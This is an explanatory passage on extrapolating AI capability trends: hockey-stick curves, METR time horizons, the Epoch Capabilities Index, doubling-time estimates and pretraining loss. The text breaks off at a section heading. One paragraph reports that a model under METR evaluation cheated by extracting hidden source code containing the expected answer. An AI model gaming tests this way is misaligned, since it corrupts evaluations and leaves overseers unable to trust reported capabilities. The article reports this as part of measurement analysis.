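# Hockey-stick forecasts of AI progress and the problem of extrapolating capability growth

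## What makes an AI forecast a hockey stick?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a chart that plots some measure of what each AI system can do against its release date. On many of these charts, the points stay near the bottom for years and then climb steeply, a shape called a hockey-stick curve. The forecaster extends the climb into the future. People disagree about how useful such a curve is for predicting the next few years. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about how to read charts, because growth at a constant percentage rate can also look like a hockey stick.

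The phrase has one history in business and another in climate science. Start-up founders who want funding learn to project a hockey stick of revenue, and Chicago Booth's *The Elusive Hockey-Stick Sales Curve* describes plans that reach $50 million or more within four or five years, which is possible but wildly optimistic. According to Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2025), when a team comes back a year later with the same forecast, the company's finance staff call it a "hockey stick on wheels". In climate science, Jerry Mahlman popularised the term for a 1999 reconstruction of past temperatures, which drift slowly downward until about 1900 and then rise sharply. An AI chart usually combines a steep rise that has already happened, as in the climate chart, with a projected one, as in a business plan, so calling it a hockey stick can express suspicion of salesmanship or warn about a measured trend.

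### Four curves and two axes

Most arguments about the shape of AI progress concern four curves, which look different on ordinary and logarithmic axes. Each step up an ordinary axis adds the same amount (10, 20, 30), while each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same factor (1, 10, 100). In the table, y is the quantity, t is time, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
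|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The same amount, b, per unit of time; a shrinking percentage | Straight line | Rises, ever less steeply |
| Exponential | y = a · e^(rt) | A constant percentage, set by r | Curves upward | Straight line |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | r(1 − y/K), which falls from r towards zero | An S that levels off at K | Nearly straight, then bends over to a flat line |
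| Hyperbolic | y = c / (s − t) | 1/(s − t), which rises without limit | Curves upward, vertical at date s | Also curves upward, vertical at date s |

Exponential growth at rate r has a fixed doubling time of 0.693/r. The logistic curve is the standard example of an S-curve, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. It stops steepening and begins to flatten at its inflection point, date m, when the quantity has reached half the ceiling K. Long before that date, the curve is very close to an exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is still 99% of r.

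In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two and the third takes one, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, that finite systems in nature typically meet some friction long before growth would become infinite, and the curve becomes S-shaped. Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Other kinds accelerate more gradually and never reach infinity at a finite date.

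### The bend that moves

An exponential has no bend, although it seems to have one on an ordinary axis. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every seven months for six years. Its value at the end of each year is roughly 3.3, 11, 35, 116, 380 and 1,248. On a chart just tall enough for the last value, the curve reaches 3% of the height after three years, 9% after four and 30% after five. The final year accounts for 70% of the rise. Most readers would see a bend soon after year four and look for something that happened then, even though the doubling time never changed.

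If the chart of the same data ends at year three, its vertical axis stops at 35. The curve reaches 9% of the chart's height after one year and 30% after two, and the bend moves to soon after year one. If the chart extends to year nine, when the quantity has passed 44,000, the bend moves to year seven, and the six-year climb that looked dramatic on the first chart looks nearly flat.

With t in months, 2 · 2^(t/7) = 2^((t + 7)/7), so doubling the exponential gives the same curve shifted by seven months. Doubling the value at the top of the axis therefore moves the apparent bend seven months later. No date on the curve is special, so a forecaster who says that AI has just reached "the knee of the curve" could have said the same in any year of the trend, using a suitably scaled chart.

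A true bend is a change of slope on a logarithmic axis. The six years above form a straight line there, with one doubling every seven months. If the doubling time had dropped to three and a half months at the end of year four, the line would have become twice as steep at that date. An ordinary axis can suggest a turning point where there was none, and it would also make this real one very hard to find. The quantity would end near 13,000 and year four would sit below 1% of the chart's height, so a reader would place the bend about a year too late.

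### The time horizon

Forecasters most often plot the time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index on the vertical axis. The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with about 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing financial trades run many times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made timed attempts at the tasks. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful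 times, which gives less weight to a single slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues described the decline with a logistic formula:

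probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For each model, the fit finds β, which sets how sharply success falls with task length, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is exactly 50%. This logistic curve describes success against task length for a single model and is unrelated to whether AI progress over the years follows an S-curve.

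Suppose a model completes 91% of the tasks that take people six minutes, 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 9% of ten-hour tasks. A curve with β = 1 fits all four figures and crosses 50% at one hour, so the model's time horizon is one hour, even though none of the tasks takes an hour. The same curve crosses 80% at 15 minutes, so the 80% time horizon is a quarter as long. This is close to the gap in real results, where Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. If a later model does as well on tasks of every length as this one does on tasks a quarter as long, its time horizon is four hours, an increase of two doublings.

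A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The figure is also imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

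Kwa and colleagues estimate a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, which it released in 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives about four minutes for GPT-4, released between the two. On a linear axis that ends at o3, GPT-4 is less than 4% of the way up and GPT-2 is indistinguishable from zero, so the plot looks like a hockey stick. On a logarithmic axis, GPT-4 is about three-fifths of the way from GPT-2 to o3. Nguyen and Fithian also stress that release dates are used only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them. The roughly exponential rise is therefore a finding rather than a product of the formula.

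### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one set of mostly software tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over long stretches. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. A benchmark can also become saturated, which means that the best models all score close to the maximum and it no longer separates them.

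Their remedy is item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores change with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best match the recorded scores.

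The benchmarks can be placed on one scale because the sets of models tested on them overlap. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while model B scores 90% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one, and the three tests have the same slope. Then A's capability equals the medium test's difficulty, B's equals the hard test's, and the hard test is as far above the medium one as the medium one is above the easy one. This places both models and all three tests on the same scale, even though A never took the hard test and B never took the easy one. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They accept that no single number can really capture what a model can do, but used one for simplicity.

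A benchmark's slope affects how progress looks on a chart of its scores. Epoch AI compares two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale: ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08. For a series of models that improves ten points at a time, from 120 to 160, the formula gives expected scores of about 0.5%, 4%, 25%, 72% and 96% on ARC-AGI, and about 12%, 23%, 39%, 59% and 76% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI scores look like a sudden breakthrough followed by a plateau and the WeirdML scores like a steady climb, though both reflect the same even progress. A hockey stick on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI progress as a whole has changed pace.

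The numbers on the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The fit uses no release dates, as with the time horizon, and no assumptions about computing power.

Time horizons and ECI scores need different axes. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line in ECI points on an ordinary axis therefore corresponds to a straight line in hours on a logarithmic axis, and both represent exponential growth in the length of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) accordingly uses the logarithm of the time horizon but leaves the ECI untransformed. "Linear" progress in the ECI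 may thus accompany a time horizon that doubles every few months. An exponential curve through the logarithms of the horizons would mean that the horizon in hours grows far faster than exponentially.

### Steepness, acceleration and continuation

Arguments about hockey sticks often conflate three questions. One is whether the past curve is steep. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so it more than tripled each year. That is steep by almost any standard, even though the growth rate itself did not increase.

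The curve is getting steeper only if that slope increases, and an ordinary axis is the wrong scale for judging this. On METR's chart, a faster trend seems to begin in 2024, and foxphilip observes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a logarithmic scale makes it easier to see. Testing whether the change is real requires more than visual inspection, because a few unusually strong models can make the end of a trend line steeper.

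Exponential growth can continue, speed up or turn out to have been the early part of an S-curve. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line, it reached tasks of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and they warned that the trend itself might change. The data can establish how fast the horizon has grown so far, but a forecaster who expects the same pace in 2030 also needs some reason to think that the causes of that growth will persist.

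## Has measured AI progress sped up?

METR saw no clear sign of a speed-up when it introduced the time horizon in 2025. It found that an exponential curve with a doubling time of about seven months fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the trend, that estimate was based on only six data points. Data from many more models and several other measures is now available.

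### The doubling time since 2024

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or rewrote were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

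METR then remeasured 14 models and fitted the trend from three starting dates. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the fit starting in 2019 uses their old values. The table gives METR's doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR published them, and the yearly growth that follows from the revised figures.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
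|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The later the starting date, the shorter the doubling time. This holds for the original tasks too, so the revision enlarged the speed-up but did not create it. The revision cut the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, making the trend steeper. From the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the revised ones. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Changing the task list alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

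METR changed the tasks again in its update of 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the additions include more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 110 days. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The new figure is almost the same as the 109 days that the original tasks gave for models since 2024, and longer than January's 89 days. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it gives no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

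Errors in the human timings could also distort the trend, because every horizon depends on them. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even if only a few people attempted it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because lengthening all the horizons by the same factor raises the line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

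Only an error that varies with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's more skilled testers worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR's trend would understate the growth.

### How long are the newest models' horizons?

METR's January 2026 estimates for a few successive models show both the growth and the uncertainty:

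| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

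Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. However, the test was running out of tasks that the model could not do. Cotra notes that of 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures left, the results on one or two tasks can change the estimate by hours.

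Choices in the analysis matter more for the same reason. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from settling on extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the recent rate.

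In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks it used. Readers could not use the chart to tell a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one.

The next difficulty was cheating, which METR (2026) detected at a higher rate when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June than for any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes lengthens the horizon and counting them as failures shortens it, so a single figure for this model would reflect the evaluators' rules as well as its ability.

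The 80% horizon may also show less of a recent speed-up than the 50% one. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, a reader describes the 80% plot as flat after GPT-4, steep while companies expanded reinforcement learning, and back on its earlier slope after o3. Another reader places Opus 4.6 on the 80% plot's straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, whereas the 50% plot shows a leap. METR regards the two trends as very similar, and these readers were judging a handful of points by eye. Still, a leap that appears at only one success rate may be partly measurement noise, so the horizons of single models are poor evidence about whether growth is still accelerating. The trend across all models is better evidence, although it depends on the starting date chosen.

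### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Anyone who has already seen the chart can pick a starting date that makes the recent trend look fast. In April 2026, Epoch AI made this harder by fitting different kinds of curve only to earlier models and checking which kind best predicted the later ones.

The test covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI combined several benchmarks into the mathematics index using the same kind of item response model as for the ECI. On WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

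Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | One constant pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
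| Piecewise linear | One straight line, or two that meet at a date chosen by the fit | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
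| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t nears t₀ |

The "reasoning split" refers to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Reasoning models appeared in 2024.

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this to the end of the record. For the other measures, it chose different first cut-off dates so that each curve had at least four or five points to start from.

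Epoch AI scored each curve by its root mean square error over the six months after each cut-off. This measure is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. Misses of 2, 4 and 6 points give an error of 4.3, compared with a plain average of 4. Testing on later data matters because a flexible curve can follow past points closely, noise included, and still predict badly. Epoch AI chose the six-month period in advance as a compromise, because a longer forecast is a harder test but the record is short.

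A company that releases models more often can also appear to progress faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared four versions of the data. One included every model that set a new record, another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two converted the records into daily values. The broad conclusions held in all four.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up when compared with a single straight-line trend since 2023. Across the three, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. They arrived at about the same time as heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so the fit can date the speed-up but cannot separate these possible causes.

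Several other accelerating curves did almost as well as the reasoning split on individual measures. Epoch AI tested each first-place result by removing one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and recalculating the errors. If another curve had lower error than the first-place curve in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI treated the two as nearly tied.

Such ties are hard to avoid over a short period. Suppose an index gains 7 points a year for two years and 14 points a year for the next two, so that its yearly values are 0, 7, 14, 28 and 42. The best-fitting quadratic curve passes within 1.2 points of all five, although its pace rises steadily and never jumps. Six months after the last value, a straight line that continues the 14-point yearly gain predicts 49 points, and the quadratic predicts about 51. Real scores are too uncertain to distinguish predictions that close. For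 example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The long-range forecasts differ much more. Four years after the last value, the line predicts 98 points and the quadratic 132.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks that, like WeirdML's, allow few attempts and no tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect any but a large change in slope. The result is a reason to doubt that progress sped up on all kinds of tasks together, but it is weak evidence that progress on tasks like WeirdML's stayed constant.

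The three measures that showed faster progress mostly test programming and mathematics. A computer can run a program against tests or compare an answer with the known solution, so a developer can reward millions of attempts without a person reading them. Rewarding the choice of a good research direction is much harder, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Companies had the means and the motive to improve their models at checkable tasks, and Epoch AI cautions that models may not have improved as much at other work. Some of METR's November tasks call for judgment, and models did worse on those than on coding.

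Naam (2026) raises a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on data about how OpenAI's staff use its models. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that the models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that a growth rate measured on benchmarks may not hold for ordinary work.

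### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%, the values are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 0.34.

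In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls further in nine months (0.12) than it would in four years at the earlier rate (less than 0.09). The typical probability that a model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and 17% a year at the later one.

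Cotra and Denain call the acceleration very striking, but its exact size is uncertain. METR gets ratios from about four to ten when it fits the trend in other ways, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

The flat part of the series is as odd as the steep part. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training, including the shift to reasoning models. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

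Part of the flatness could be an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used a different one from GPT-4o onwards, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 100. If the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 200 tokens, the loss per token is 0.50. If the new one cuts it into 180 longer tokens, the loss per token is 0.56, so the model looks worse even though it predicts the passage equally well. A switch in 2024 could hide some progress then, but it could not produce a steep fall two years later. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its text sample is small.

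A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. On this account, OpenAI applied its accumulated research all at once and then trained larger models with computing power it had not yet used. gw does not consider this proven, but treats it as the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

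If the catch-up account is right and OpenAI was working through a backlog, forecasters should expect the loss to fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. Averaged from GPT-3.5 to November 2026, the two fitted lines fall by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. This chart would help test gw's account, because a smooth curve would suggest that the sudden fall over time came mainly from larger training runs.

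Anthropic's figures give some support to the catch-up account. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's loss curve. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the contrast to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the catch-up account, since the curve bends less for the company that had not stalled. The two companies measured their models on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A stall at OpenAI also cannot explain the apparent acceleration at Anthropic.

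METR expected a sharp fall in loss to show up in models' benchmark scores too, because it thinks that loss probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence. Yet neither the ECI nor METR's own composite, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break at the corresponding time. In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested that this is because scores also depend on how well models use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer before they answer. Progress in this skill can raise scores even when the loss barely changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

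Suppose an index rises by ten points a year. In one year, nine points come from better use of output tokens and one from lower loss. In the next, three come from output tokens and seven from lower loss. The contribution from loss has grown sevenfold, but the index still rises at the same rate. METR's researchers say that the balance between these two factors has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed the loss.

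The explanation is plausible, but it requires one source of progress to slow just as the other accelerates. METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. The bend may also be too recent to stand out from the noise in the indices.

### One speed-up or two?

The best-supported speed-up dates from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI, starting in April 2024, and by 40% on METR's time horizon, starting that October. The size of the speed-up depends on the measure and the method, since comparing reasoning models with other models gave a factor of two to three. All these results show progress speeding up at about the same time.

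Evidence for a second speed-up comes mainly from trends at individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of forum notes, separates the ECI trend by developer and finds that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI led the field after its acceleration, and Anthropic later overtook it. On this reading, each company's pace roughly doubled once, and the frontier's pace did not double twice.

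This affects how to read METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the estimate with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The Anthropic data are sparse and noisy, so the similarity between the two breaks is suggestive at best.

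A forecaster can therefore treat faster progress since 2024 as established for programming and mathematics, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months as a fair description of METR's recent results. Projecting that the doubling time will keep shrinking is a much stronger claim, because it requires repeated accelerations across the field. So far, the signs of a second acceleration are a late break in the trend at Anthropic and a fall in loss that may partly reflect a recovery at OpenAI.

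## Does the vertical axis measure what forecasters want to project?

A doubling time of 3.6 months describes growth in hours of human work. The same progress can produce a curve of a different shape when measured in another unit. Suppose the best model's time horizon is one hour in year 0 and doubles every year. A manager divides a long project into pieces as long as that horizon and gives the model one piece at a time. If the model never fails, the manager makes one handoff per hour of work in year 0 and one per 16 hours of work in year 4.

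| Year | Time horizon | Doublings since year 0 | Hand-overs saved since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 94% |

All three columns describe the same models, but the hours rise faster and faster, the doublings rise steadily and the savings level off. Rescaling the vertical axis can straighten or bend any rising curve, because it keeps the models in the same order but stretches some of the gaps between them and shrinks others.

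Percentage scores on any one benchmark must eventually flatten, even if models keep improving at the same pace, because they can't exceed 100%. Task length has no such limit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with the share of METR's tasks that each model completed, and finds that six extra percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. A steady gain of 12 points a year therefore quadruples the horizon every year. The same progress is a straight line on a chart of scores and a hockey stick on a chart of hours.

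### What makes a unit the right one

To say that progress is speeding up, a forecaster needs an interval scale, on which equal distances stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius qualifies, since warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks. Lewis doubts that any measure of AI capability is even an interval scale. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at the subject than one who scores 4, but it doesn't follow that the first pupil is 50% better.

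Chess ratings come closer to a proper unit. An extra 100 points improves a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent, and being good at chess is almost the same as winning games. Programming involves more than winning coding contests, so a model that beats another in 999 contests out of 1,000 is not a thousand times better at writing software.

The spacing of ECI scores comes from the index's logistic formula. Under this formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% is three. Other formulas fit the benchmark scores about as well but would space the models differently. The choice of formula has little effect on the overall picture, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

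Claude Opus 4.6 has more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to hours, Lewis notes, that update would have added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the curve is exponential partly because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential gains in human time, and the logarithm of the horizon would be the more natural unit.

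Lewis allows that time may be the right measure of capability. The better unit depends on the use: hours are more useful for estimating how large a project a company could delegate, while their logarithm is a better guide to how large an improvement the next model will be.

The choice of tests can also change the shape of a curve, which Lewis offers as a possible explanation of the 2024 speed-up. According to METR, its revised set combines 66 very short tasks, each a single step of software work, with 157 longer tasks and five research-engineering ones. Small gains in reliability matter far more on the longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and increasing the rate per step to 98% raises that to 67%. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up once models have mastered the single-step tasks.

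The ECI may have a similar fault. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On average, they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, separates them less sharply. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it does not show that the pace was constant. But if both measures began to favour reasoning models at about the same time, their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it appears.

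### When longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that could rise steeply in one range and gently in another.

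Their fuller model also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities between related tasks. It accounts for repeated attempts too, because an AI model tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. In 83% of cases, an AI model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The fitted curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement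 came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Most of the increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour falls in the flat range, so part of that increase came from tasks that were longer but hardly more difficult. The estimates for the strongest models barely change.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the points, once rescaled, almost coincided with METR's. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

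A range of much longer tasks that barely differ in difficulty would distort forecasts more. The longest task in the revised set takes people about 30 hours, and beyond that, difficulty may rise faster or more slowly with length. If two-week tasks were barely harder for AI than two-day ones, a small improvement would raise the time horizon from two days to two weeks, and the chart would turn sharply upward. If difficulty rose unusually fast, the chart would flatten while models kept improving.

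In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat range. People can rarely split up an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it did work, the horizon would grow much faster than ability, although people could still delegate far more.

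### Too few long tasks

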